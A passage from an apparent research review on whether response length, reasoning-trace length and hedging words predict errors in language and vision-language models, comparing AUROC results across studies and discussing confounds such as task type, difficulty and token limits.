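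| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | AUROC of length within the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 187 characters, 20.8% wrong | 339 characters, 29.8% wrong | 0.449 |
| Open-ended report | 1,229 characters, 95.7% wrong | 2,084 characters, 86.9% wrong | 0.645 |
| Possible diagnoses | 1,834 characters, 97.2% wrong | 2,752 characters, 96.5% wrong | 0.789 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, length had an AUROC of 0.898. Based on the error rates in the table, a score that recorded only whether the request was a yes-or-no question would have reached about 0.91. Length therefore added almost nothing to what a user could predict about Gemini's errors from the request alone. The same calculation gives 0.90 for the open model InternVL2, compared with 0.908 for length, and 0.85 for LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 0.881 for length. Wang and Li also found AUROCs of 0.765 to 0.798 for length within groups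 of X-rays of similar complexity, but each group still mixes the three requests.

Even the 0.789 for possible diagnoses may reflect the choice of models more than their uncertainty. One of the six, BiomedCLIP, matches the image against a fixed list of findings and prints the ones that fit instead of composing text, so its responses to this request are only about 128 characters long. It was wrong 79.1% of the time, compared with 96.5% to 98.8% for the other five. If the 0.789 pools all six models, as it appears to, a score that only separated BiomedCLIP from the rest would have reached 0.77. For open-ended reports, such a score would reach only 0.56, so length itself probably contributes some information to the 0.645 there.

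BiomedCLIP also explains why the error rate does not rise steadily with length. When Wang and Li sorted the responses into five equal groups from shortest to longest, the error rates were 59.1%, 34.6%, 74.7%, 92.9% and 97.3%. The shortest group had a higher error rate than the next one because it contained many of BiomedCLIP's responses, so selecting the shortest responses would not have selected the most reliable ones.

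### Summaries and answers based on a source text

The same pattern appears in text-only tasks. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* includes RAGTruth, a collection of model responses based on a source text, such as summaries and answers to questions about a passage. Human annotators marked every stretch of text that the source did not support, and a response counted as an error if it had at least one mark. Under this rule, the error rate for Llama 2 13B rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest, as mentioned earlier.

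Token count had an AUROC of 0.75 on these responses, while the best uncertainty measure tested reached 0.69. Its AUROC was lower on the responses of two other models from 2023, at 0.70 for Mistral 7B and 0.60 for Llama 2 7B. Within the five length groups, its AUROC averaged only 0.54 to 0.57.

This drop does not show that length is unimportant, because grouping leaves little variation in length within each group, as in the experiments by Braun and colleagues. If the error rate rose smoothly from 0.27 to 0.85, it would rise by about 0.15 from one group to the next. Within a middle group, it would also rise by about 0.15 from the shortest response to the longest, which gives an AUROC of about 0.55. The observed values are therefore roughly what a steady effect of length would produce, but they could also arise if length only separated different kinds of task. RAGTruth mixes summaries, answers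 and descriptions of structured data, which may differ in both length and difficulty. The study notes that the groups do not isolate a causal effect of length.

The labeling rule also matters, because a single unsupported phrase makes a whole response an error. A long response that is almost entirely sound therefore counts the same as a short one that is entirely wrong. Most of the passages marked as unsupported were short. Of the 1,110 Llama 2 13B responses with a mark, only 479 had marks on at least 10% of their tokens, and 90 had marks on at least 25%.

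In the study's other tasks, the relation depended on what the model was asked to do. For short factual questions, the AUROC of token count was between 0.59 and 0.64. For long encyclopedia-style texts it was about 0.5, but this result means little because almost all of Llama 2 13B's responses reached the 256-token limit.

The most striking case involved questions about things that do not exist, where the right response is to say so. Token count distinguished right from wrong responses with an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama 2 13B, but only 0.66 and 0.57 for the other two models. Short responses were more often right, probably because a refusal takes a sentence or two, while an invented description can go on much longer. On these questions, a model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge writes less, so a short response does not mean the model was sure of an answer.

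### When only one choice counts

*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether response length could serve as a proxy for confidence and found no useful relation. The researchers gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered once from the question alone and once with a report of evidence that another system had retrieved and summarized.

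Farajiamiri and colleagues found that, without the evidence, correct responses had a median length of 280 tokens and incorrect ones 256. With the evidence, the medians were 660 and 668. They report the differences as Cliff's delta, the chance that a random correct response is longer than a random incorrect one minus the chance that it is shorter. Delta was 0.04 without the evidence and −0.004 with it. As an uncertainty score, length would therefore have an AUROC of 0.48 without the evidence and 0.502 with it, no better than guessing.

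Comparing the two conditions also gives evidence against a simple link between length and error. When the prompt included the evidence report, the added material made responses more than twice as long, but the average share of models that answered a question correctly rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

This study and HalluCXR both concern radiology and include recent models, but their results for length are very different. The grading probably explains much of this. In a multiple-choice test, only the chosen option can be right or wrong, however long the response is, whereas an open-ended report can be wrong because of any finding it mentions or leaves out.

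The multiple-choice result also counts against the idea that doubt generally makes models write more, though not decisively. The comparison pools 34 models whose accuracy without the evidence ranged from 37% to 88%. If the more accurate models also tend to write more, that could cancel out any tendency of individual models to write more when unsure. Ruling this out would require separate results for each model.

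### Doubt or more claims?

Length and error can be related even if doubt has no effect on length. Suppose that a response makes n claims and that each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The probability of at least one error is

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets each claim wrong 5% of the time, a response with 10 claims contains at least one error 40% of the time, and one with 30 claims does 79% of the time. If half of the responses have 10 claims and half have 30, length as an uncertainty score predicts which responses contain an error with an AUROC of 0.70, even though the model is equally reliable on every claim. Token count reached AUROCs in this range on RAGTruth.

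This mechanism is enough to explain some of the results above. In *HalluCXR*, Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on 20.8% of the yes-or-no questions, each of which concerns a single finding. If it were wrong equally often, and independently, on each of the 12 findings checked in its open-ended reports, 94% of those reports would contain an error. The actual rate was 95.7%. The match is this close partly by luck, because the yes-or-no questions mostly asked about findings that were present, and for GPT-5.1 the same calculation gives 99% when the actual rate was 86.9%. But the calculation shows that reports can be wrong far more often than single answers even if the model is no more uncertain when writing them.

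For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, the error rate rises from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest fifth. The formula gives a rough test of whether the number of claims can explain the whole increase. If claims are equally reliable in both groups, the longest fifth would need about six times as many claims as the shortest. If it has only three times as many, its claims must also be less reliable.

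The extra tests by Zhang and colleagues on longer texts have a similar problem. They asked models to solve problems in steps of fewer than ten tokens and counted a solution as verbose if *any* step was too long. Verbose solutions did worse, by 24.54 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU. But a problem that needs more steps gives the model more chances to break the limit and to make a mistake. The same applies to their trip-planning test, where Llama 3 8B scored 15.18% with concise plans and 3.62% with verbose ones, since a trip to more cities takes more steps to plan.

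Some evidence suggests that claims become less reliable as a text goes on. If so, the formula with a fixed e is too simple. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) examined three vision-language models describing 500 photographs and found that they named objects that were not in the picture more often in the later parts of a description. This may be because a model mentions the obvious things first, or because errors lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Progress*, which found that wrong answers were longer and more variable in length than right ones, describes the second process as a snowball effect, in which a model that has made a mistake keeps writing and makes further mistakes to fit, so that the error causes the extra length rather than resulting from it.

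How much errors rise with length also depends on training. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) trained vision-language models to prefer descriptions that agreed with their own answers to simpler questions about the image. One of the trained models had a lower rate of false content at 80% of the maximum length than the original model at 40%. A length threshold that works for one model may therefore fail for its next version.

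### How to tell the explanations apart

Sorting finished responses by length cannot separate these mechanisms, because they would all lead to more errors in longer responses. A better design would start by asking one model the same question many times and comparing its longer answers with its shorter ones. This removes the differences between questions and between models that complicate all the studies above.

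The next step would be to split each answer into claims and grade each one separately. If only the number of claims matters, the error rate per claim should be the same in long and short answers. Comparing the first few claims of each answer would then help distinguish doubt from the snowball effect. Doubt that exists before the model starts writing should make even the opening claims of long answers less reliable, while a snowball effect should appear only after the first mistake. Comparing claims in the same position also controls for the tendency to put the surest facts first.

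Finally, the researchers would need a measure of doubt that does not come from the text they are grading. They could use the semantic entropy of separate short answers to the question, or a probe that makes its prediction before the model writes anything. This matters most for comparisons between questions, where doubt varies more than it does between repeated answers to the same one. The explanations then make different predictions:

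| If long answers contain more errors because of | Error rate per claim in long answers | Opening claims of long answers | Words per claim on questions with high doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More claims | The same | As reliable as in short answers | The same |
| Doubt that produces words | Higher | Less reliable | More |
| A snowball effect | Higher | As reliable as in short answers | The same |

More than one row can apply at once. An unsure model might add words around a single claim, as in verbosity compensation, or add more claims, as when it lists several candidate answers. In the second case, doubt would lead to errors by causing the model to make more claims.

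Existing studies contain parts of this design. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* split the encyclopedia-style texts into claims and checked each one. Mistral 7B made 39 claims per text on average, of which 27% had support in the reference material, while Llama 2 13B made 19, of which 42% had support. Mistral was less reliable per claim as well as longer, so a fixed error rate cannot explain the difference between these two models. Llama 2 7B made 35 claims, of which 37% had support. But a comparison of three different models is weak evidence of what any one of them does when it is unsure.

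*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* changed the image or the preceding text and observed where in the description false objects appeared. The results suggested that the model's context may be an underlying cause of these errors, and that length may simply accompany it.

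## Observed reasoning traces: is longer reasoning a sign of error?

A long report can be wrong in more places than a short one, which makes its length hard to interpret. Reasoning traces mostly avoid this problem because researchers usually grade only the final answer. In most studies, wrong answers still follow longer traces than correct ones do. Researchers disagree about why, and the pattern does not hold on every task.

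### Trace length compared with stated confidence

The main evidence that trace length works as an uncertainty measure comes from an October 2025 paper by Devic and colleagues, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They tested six reasoning models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024 that writes no separate trace. Four had 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and two had 7 billion. Their developers had trained them further on worked solutions from stronger models, or by rewarding correct answers, a step called reasoning post-training.

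The models answered questions from ten datasets, including medical exams, general-knowledge tests and trivia. Depending on which of three prompts was used, they gave their confidence as a phrase such as "Highly Likely", as a number from 0 to 100, or through a list of five candidate answers. Averaged over datasets and prompts, the AUROC of trace length was within 0.02 to 0.03 of the AUROC of verbalized confidence for every model. The AUROC of trace length stayed about the same with a plain prompt that did not mention confidence.

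Results differ widely between datasets. For OpenThinker2, one of the larger models, scores for trace length ranged from 0.616 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, to 0.810 on TriviaQA, with an average of 0.728. Sequence probability had a similar average of 0.744, which is expected if it covers the whole trace and so mostly reflects length.

Length was a much weaker signal for the original Qwen2.5 models. It averaged 0.558 for the 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.618 for verbalized confidence. On NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions, length scored 0.434, so longer responses were slightly more likely to be right. Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning post-training changes how trace length relates to accuracy, and they link the signal to the number of forking tokens in a trace. They also warn that some findings could be peculiar to Qwen, because all six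 reasoning models descend from it.

### Is length only a sign of a hard question?

Harder questions tend to need more steps and lead to more errors, so trace length might only reflect how hard the question is. In that case, length would still help a user who has no other way to judge the difficulty, but it would not help distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same question.

To test this, Devic and colleagues ran OpenThinker2 on 10,000 questions from DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset with difficulty ratings based on several responses from GPT-4o. They sorted the questions into six groups by rating and computed the AUROC of trace length and verbalized confidence within each group. Both did better than guessing in every group. Traces that led to correct answers got longer as the rating rose, which confirms that length partly reflects difficulty.

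The test shows that length helps predict correctness beyond GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, but it does not rule out difficulty as the explanation. Questions with the same rating can differ in how hard they are for OpenThinker2. Suppose that half the questions in a group are easier for the model, which answers them with short traces and gets 95% right, while the other half are harder, and it answers them with long traces and gets 60% right. Length would then have an AUROC of 0.75 within the group, even if it did not help predict which attempts at a given question were right. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that other measures of difficulty, such as how long a person takes, might track trace length more closely.

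OpenThinker2 may also be a favorable case for treating length as a sign of error. Its developers wanted difficult training questions and used the length of a stronger model's traces to judge difficulty. Devic and colleagues think this partly explains why length works so well for the OpenThinker models.

Both length and verbalized confidence tended to be less informative on hard questions that the model mostly got wrong, so Devic and colleagues suggest that other signals may be better there. On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses could explain part of this decline. Under Althoubi's ceiling formula, the best possible AUROC on four-option questions is 0.98 for a model with 90% accuracy but only 0.72 for one with 37%. Guessing is much less likely to succeed on DeepMath, where the model must produce the answer itself. The decline there may simply occur because a group of questions that are all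 hard has less variation in difficulty for length to reflect.

### Right and wrong attempts at the same problem

A stronger test compares several attempts by one model at the same problem. Yi, Wang and Li (2025) did this in *ShorterBetter*, a paper on shortening traces, using two small reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made both by training Qwen models on the output of its much larger R1.

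Yi and colleagues had both models answer each of 150 mathematics problems ten times. They dropped the problems on which all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong, then compared the average lengths of right and wrong responses to each remaining problem. Wrong responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer for the smaller model and 5,910 tokens longer for the larger one. For comparison, the larger model's responses averaged about 5,000 tokens on the Minerva problem set and 11,400 on the harder AIME set.

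Differences between problems therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The extra length could still come from trouble that compounds as the model reasons, rather than from doubt at the start. In one example from Yi and colleagues, a problem about dog walkers asks for a nonzero value of x, but the smaller model keeps getting x = 0 and starting again. In another, the trace breaks down into disconnected words, many of them "Wait".

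Limits on response length can add to the gap, because a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong and is also as long as a response can be. Yi and colleagues set a limit of 16,000 tokens. Althoubi allowed 32,768, but his figures imply that 25% to 35% of each reasoning model's wrong responses on AIME contained no answer, apparently in most cases because they reached the limit. On MATH-500, which is easier, the share was 7% to 11%.

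This can noticeably raise the AUROC. If 30% of wrong responses stop at the limit and length has an AUROC of 0.80 for the rest, the overall figure is 0.86. The increase has little practical value, because a user can already see that the truncated responses contain no answer. Reporting the AUROC with and without them would show how useful length is when the model gives an answer.

### Does the signal require reasoning training?

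Althoubi's September 2026 study challenges the claim that reasoning post-training creates the link between length and error. It covers eight models, counting each Qwen3 mode separately: two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, two Olmo 3 models that always reason, and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning post-training. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 responses. Length here means everything the model generated, so for models without a trace it is the length of the worked solution in the reply.

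On MATH-500, length had a mean AUROC of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. Althoubi had predicted in writing that the link would be stronger with reasoning, and he reports that the prediction failed. The table gives each model's results. The last column subtracts the drop he reports between MATH-500 and the other four benchmarks combined.

| Model | Reasoning | AUROC of length on MATH-500 | AUROC on the other four benchmarks |
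|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 0.929 | 0.709 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Yes | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3 32B | On | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Yes | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3 32B | Off | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 0.838 | 0.727 |

The Gemma models are the best evidence that response length can be a strong signal without reasoning post-training. Token limits do not explain their high scores on MATH-500, because fewer than 1% of their wrong responses lacked an answer. The scores are probably high because almost any model writes out its working on mathematics problems. Gemma 3 27B wrote 771 tokens per problem on average, enough for the length to vary with the problem.

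The Qwen3 comparison has limited relevance to this question because both modes have had reasoning post-training. Switching reasoning off only stops the model from writing a trace. Length was also slightly more informative with reasoning on, by 0.030 for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger one. The averages on MATH-500 are equal only when Gemma is included.

On the other four benchmarks, every reasoning model had a higher AUROC than every non-reasoning model (means of 0.752 and 0.719). This is closer to what Devic and colleagues would expect, but the difference is small. Responses that ran out of tokens may account for some of that difference, since they made up a larger share of the reasoning models' errors on AIME. Reasoning post-training is not necessary for a strong length signal in mathematics, but it may strengthen the signal elsewhere.

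### Does answer format explain the disagreement?

Althoubi's explanation is that the two studies used different kinds of questions. His open-ended mathematics problems require the model to produce an answer, and the amount of working varies widely with difficulty. He describes Devic and colleagues' datasets as knowledge and multiple-choice tests on which response length "barely varies".

His own results fit this explanation. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on the three open-ended benchmarks and 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice ones. The multiple-choice range is similar to what Devic and colleagues found. Length did no better than guessing in the radiology test by Farajiamiri and colleagues, which was also multiple-choice.

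But factors other than format could also produce this difference. Althoubi's three open-ended benchmarks are all competition mathematics, while his multiple-choice questions cover science and other academic subjects, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of format from that of subject. Lucky guesses also lower the scores on GPQA-Diamond, the four-option science test. They matter much less on MMLU-Pro, where having ten options keeps the maximum possible score at 0.98 or higher for all eight models.

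Responses to multiple-choice questions can be long. Qwen3 8B with reasoning averaged 9,458 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark, and 5,251 on MATH-500. These averages don't show how much the lengths vary, but traces this long could vary a lot.

Two of the datasets that Devic and colleagues used, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for free-text answers instead of multiple-choice ones. OpenThinker2's AUROCs for length were 0.810 on TriviaQA and 0.746 on NonambigQA. Its AUROCs on the other eight datasets averaged a lower 0.715, as Althoubi's explanation predicts. However, four of those eight had higher AUROCs than NonambigQA, including the medical exam MedQA at 0.795.

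Format also does not explain the contrast that led Devic and colleagues to their conclusion. The original Qwen2.5 models and the reasoning models answered the same questions in the same formats, but length was more informative for the reasoning models. The two studies may instead be compatible because mathematics gets models to write out their working with or without reasoning post-training, whereas on a trivia question a model without that training may write about the same amount whether or not it knows the answer. Neither study tests this directly. Giving models the same mathematics problems with and without answer options would at least separate the effect of format from that of subject.

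### A task where longer traces go with better scores

Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, found a weak relation in the opposite direction. They gave models the text of 292 research papers and asked them to reconstruct each paper's diagram of causes and effects. The diagrams have an average of 25 factors and 37 arrows. Another language model graded the results using F1, a score that is higher when more of the included factors and arrows are valid and fewer are missing.

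Longer traces went with higher scores for five of the six models whose traces were visible:

| Model | Correlation between trace length and F1 |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.168 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.163 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.096 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.093 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.030 |

Only the correlations for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 are statistically distinguishable from zero, and even for these two, length accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. The only negative correlation is for Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average score was 0.50 in the quarter of responses with the shortest traces and 0.58 in the quarter with the longest.

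The scoring probably contributes to this pattern. The models' main weakness was leaving things out. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.853 for the validity of its arrows but only 0.305 for recovering those in the original diagram. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find missing arrows, and each one it finds can raise the score, whereas a mathematics problem with one final answer offers no partial credit.

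Differences in paper length could also create the correlation. Longer papers mentioned more of the diagram's factors, and models did better when more factors appeared in the text. If longer papers also led to longer traces, trace length and score would rise together even if the extra reasoning did not help. Saklad and colleagues found that some of QwQ's longest traces consisted of repeated small formatting changes, so a long trace does not always mean more work on the problem. On this task, treating long traces as a warning sign would be slightly worse than guessing for most of the models.

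### People and models on problems they get wrong

People also take longer over hard problems, but they can give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared the time people spent on problems with the trace lengths of six open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The main task was H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles that people solve by editing a grid.

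Puzzles that took people longer also tended to get longer traces from the five models in this comparison, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. The models' traces were instead about 31% longer for failed attempts than for successful ones.

Some of the people who failed had not given up quickly. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Wang suggests that it makes sense to continue only while the expected benefit of another step justifies the resources it uses. For people, those resources are time and effort, whereas training may have rewarded models for writing long responses whether or not the extra text helps. The study does not test this explanation.

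The H-ARC results also give a rough idea of how much of the link between length and error comes from puzzle difficulty. Across all puzzles, the models' wrong traces were about 2.2 times as long as their right ones. Among attempts at the same puzzle, they were about 1.3 times as long, roughly a third of the original difference on a logarithmic scale. However, each model tried each puzzle only once, so the adjusted figure compares different models on the same puzzle, whereas *ShorterBetter* compares repeated attempts by a single model.

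Length was informative on this task despite low accuracy. The four models with the most data solved only 5% to 20% of the puzzles, but the length differences between their right and wrong traces correspond to AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.99, assuming bell-shaped distributions of log length. H-ARC mixes easy and hard puzzles, so this result supports the idea that the decline on DeepMath's hardest questions comes from their narrow range of difficulty.

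Wang found a similar pattern on INTUIT, a test of everyday physical and social reasoning. On the same question, the models' traces were about 39% longer in failed attempts than in successful ones. People's successful attempts were about 11% longer than their failed ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

The results on Cortes, a set of two-choice logic questions, are harder to interpret. Overall, every reasoning model wrote longer traces on its wrong answers, and the differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.72 to 0.92. These values are high for questions with only two options, which is further evidence against a simple explanation by format. DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate trace, also wrote more when it was wrong. But when Wang compared the reasoning models with one another on the same questions, the right answers had longer traces. The direction reversed again in an analysis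 that included people's times. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, too few to settle the direction.

Wang also compared the wording of right and wrong traces. He counted hedges and related markers, such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me reconsider", per 1,000 characters, and adjusted for trace length, model and question. On H-ARC, wrong traces had about 0.4 more of these markers per 1,000 characters than right traces of the same length (coefficient for a correct answer −0.435, 95% confidence interval −0.69 to −0.18).

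On Cortes the coefficient was −0.817, but its interval runs from −2.45 to 0.82, so the data are compatible with no difference or a difference in either direction. Wrong traces there differed more clearly from right ones in repetition. Their share of five-word sequences that repeated earlier text was 7.4 percentage points higher than in right traces of similar length.

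## Hedging words and what remains of them once length is removed

On one puzzle task, Wang found more hedges in wrong reasoning traces than in correct ones of the same length. Most studies of hedging count hedging words, and a count is hard to interpret because hedges and length affect each other. Suppose a model writes "maybe" or "wait" about once every 200 tokens, however sure it is. A 1,000-token trace will contain about 5 hedges and a 10,000-token trace about 50, so counting hedges ranks the traces almost exactly as counting tokens would.

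Hedging also affects length, because a hedge often begins a longer passage. After writing "Wait, is that right?", a model may check its last step or start again with another method. Hard problems can increase both hedging and length.

### Abstentions are often short

Doubt can also shorten a response, since a model can write "I don't know" and stop. Models probably did this on the questions about nonexistent things in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* On a trivia question with a one-word answer, however, "I don't know" is longer than the answer.

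Few studies directly measure the length of abstentions, partly because researchers merge abstentions with hedged answers. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put "I don't know" and "I am not sure but maybe ..." in the same category, expressed uncertainty. They asked two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions in many paraphrases. A question fell into this category if no attempt at it was correct and at least one attempt expressed doubt. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the category held 2% of the questions that the models got wrong. Adding an instruction that invited the models to write "I don't know" raised the share to 32%, so whether doubt appears in the text depends heavily on the prompt.

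Abstentions can also hide a link between length and error. For example, a model might answer 60 questions correctly in 20 tokens each, answer 20 wrongly in 60 tokens each, and abstain on another 20 in 5 tokens each. Without the abstentions, length predicts errors with an AUROC of 1. If abstentions count as errors, half of the errors are longer than every correct answer and half are shorter, so the AUROC drops to 0.5.

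### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues used entropy, rather than a list of hedges, to find forking tokens, which typically occur where the model's next-token distribution is spread out. They had two reasoning models, OpenThinker2 and Skywork-OR1, and the original Qwen2.5 32B answer questions from ten datasets. At each position they computed the entropy over the 30 most likely tokens, then averaged it for each distinct token across its occurrences. The forking tokens for each model and dataset were the 50 with the highest averages among tokens that appeared in at least 20 responses. A trace's uncertainty score is the total number of times these 50 tokens occur in it.

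Forking tokens include many hedges and many other words. Across all ten datasets, Skywork-OR1's top 50 tokens by average entropy include "Probably", "Perhaps", "wait" and "maybe", along with "outline", "People" and "One". The token "maybe" ranks only 43rd, with an average entropy of 1.16, roughly that of an even choice among three tokens.

In the two reasoning models, the count of forking tokens rises and falls with trace length. The median rank correlation across the ten datasets is well above 0.8. The AUROCs, averaged over the datasets, are also nearly the same:

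| Score | Qwen2.5 32B | OpenThinker2 | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.595 | 0.728 | 0.693 |
| Count of 50 forking tokens | 0.586 | 0.738 | 0.699 |
| Count and length combined | 0.606 | 0.739 | 0.702 |
| Count of the best single forking token | 0.579 | 0.724 | 0.702 |

For OpenThinker2, adding length to the count raises the AUROC by only 0.001, which is consistent with the two carrying nearly the same information. The best single token was "maybe" on seven of the ten datasets. The best token's AUROC is somewhat inflated, because Devic and colleagues chose the token for each dataset using the same responses on which they report its AUROC.

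They also tried a fixed list of six markers: "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or". Averaged over the datasets, its AUROC was within 0.02 of the AUROC of trace length for all four of the larger reasoning models. But "or" is common in any long text, and the search pattern printed in the paper would also match words that end in "or", such as "for" and "doctor", so the count would already be close to a measure of length.

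### Hedge counts after subtracting length

Althoubi tested whether a hedge count adds information beyond length. For Qwen3 8B with reasoning on, the number of expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" had an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500, compared with 0.868 for length alone.

Althoubi then ranked the responses by hedge count and by length, predicted each response's hedge rank from its length rank, and used the difference as a new score. A response scores high only if it has more hedges than its length would predict. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, and Althoubi concludes that hedge counts are just a proxy for length. A rough calculation from the three AUROCs implies a rank correlation of about 0.87 between hedge count and length, similar to what Devic and colleagues found for forking tokens.

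In a second test he divided the hedge count by length. This density had an AUROC of 0.611, compared with 0.815 for the raw count (slightly above the 0.807 he gives in the first test). Since 0.611 is still better than guessing, the results of the two tests conflict on whether any signal remains once length is removed. One possible reason is that dividing by length removes its effect only if hedges grow in proportion to it. If a 1,000-token solution contains 5 hedges and a 10,000-token solution contains 100, the density doubles from 5 to 10 per 1,000 tokens and still tracks length. The remaining signal could therefore come from length or from a real difference in how often the model hedges.

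In the first test, which covered one model on one benchmark, the hedge count did not help among responses of equal length. It should have helped if hedges and length were two independent, imperfect measures of the same uncertainty, so the result counts against the claim that hedges are a separate source of evidence.

The test does not rule out a link between hedges and doubt. Doubt may lead a model to write "wait", and each "wait" may lead to more checking, which lengthens the response. Hedges would then be linked to errors through length, and controlling for length would remove much of the effect the test was meant to find. Only experiments that remove or insert such phrases can settle this.

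It is also unclear how far the result generalizes, because Althoubi reports the adjusted score for only two of his eight models. For the second, Gemma 3 12B, the adjustment lowered the hedge count's AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148. This is more likely to mean that Gemma's solutions rarely contain hedges, so that most of them tie at zero, than that extra hedges are a strong sign of a right answer. When hedge counts are tied, subtracting the part predicted by length ranks the responses by length in reverse, with the longest getting the lowest uncertainty scores. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so length in reverse would score 0.107, not far from 0.148.

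When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals, including hedging, length and agreement between samples, hedging got a weight close to zero in most models. A small weight may only mean that agreement and the other signals already provide the same information. Length, for example, got a weight of −0.015 for Qwen3 8B with reasoning on, despite its high AUROC.

Some results from Devic and colleagues suggest that hedges can add information on other tasks. On NonambigQA, their set of short factual questions, the six-marker count beat trace length by 0.011 to 0.093 for all four larger reasoning models and for Qwen2.5 32B, with both prompts. If the count were only an imperfect measure of length, it would be unlikely to beat length in all ten comparisons. The largest differences were for Qwen2.5, whose response length was almost uninformative on these questions.

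### Comparing hedges with checks

A model that writes "maybe" and then verifies the step is in a different position from one that writes "maybe" and moves on. *SELFDOUBT* builds this idea into a score, the hedge-to-verify ratio:

HVR = h / (v + 1)

The score is h / (v + 1), where h is the number of hedges in the trace and v is the number of phrases that introduce a check, such as "let me check" or "substitute back". A trace with 6 hedges and 2 checks scores 2, and one with 6 hedges and 5 checks scores 1. Adding 1 avoids division by zero.

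Each tested model has its own lists of words for doubt and for checking. To build them, the researchers first had several language models propose words for each list, and kept those that came up consistently as starting words. They then collected 90 traces from each tested model and took phrases of up to three words that occurred in at least nine traces. A program that measures similarity of meaning added a phrase to one of the two lists if the phrase was clearly closer to that list's starting words. This step requires no information about which answers were right.

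The tests covered seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, for 21 combinations. Four models provided full reasoning traces, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash provided only summaries. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Score | Full traces | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.751 |
| Trace length | 0.674 | 0.726 | 0.696 |
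| Verbalized confidence | 0.748 | 0.742 | 0.745 |
| Ratio and verbalized confidence | 0.798 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
| Length and verbalized confidence | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.775 |

The ratio beat length in 10 of the 12 combinations with full traces, but in only 5 of the 9 with summaries. The gap was clearest for Qwen3 14B on a set of varied reasoning tasks, where length had an AUROC of 0.524 and the ratio had 0.746. A score that only tracked length could hardly do that, so the wording of these traces carries information beyond their length. Once verbalized confidence was added, however, the ratio's advantage over length across all 21 combinations was no longer statistically significant. All the questions were multiple-choice, where length tends to be a weaker signal than in open-ended mathematics.

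The ratio of hedges to checks plus one only partly removes the effect of length. If a longer trace has ten times as many of both, 4 hedges and 3 checks become 40 and 30, and the ratio rises from 1 to 1.29. In a trace with no checks, the ratio equals the hedge count, so it depends on length as much as the count does.

In the best-known result from *SELFDOUBT*, 96.1% of traces without any hedges led to a correct answer, compared with about 80% of all traces. Traces without hedges made up 25.4% of the total. Length could account for some of the difference in accuracy. A model that hedges at random about once every 1,000 tokens would produce no hedge in 61% of its 500-token traces but in fewer than 1% of its 5,000-token traces. Selecting traces without hedges therefore tends to select short ones, so a fair comparison would be with an equal number of each model's shortest traces.

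The researchers also checked by hand the 54 hedge-free traces whose answers the benchmark marked wrong. They judged only 8 to be real errors and attributed the rest to faulty grading or ambiguous questions. Regrading those answers as correct would bring the accuracy to 99.4%. The check could only raise the figure, because they did not look for mistakes among the answers marked right. The rule also works differently for different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedges in 53.3% of its summaries, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote none in 0.9%. That was only seven cases, and four of them were correct.

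### What reasoning training does to expressions of doubt

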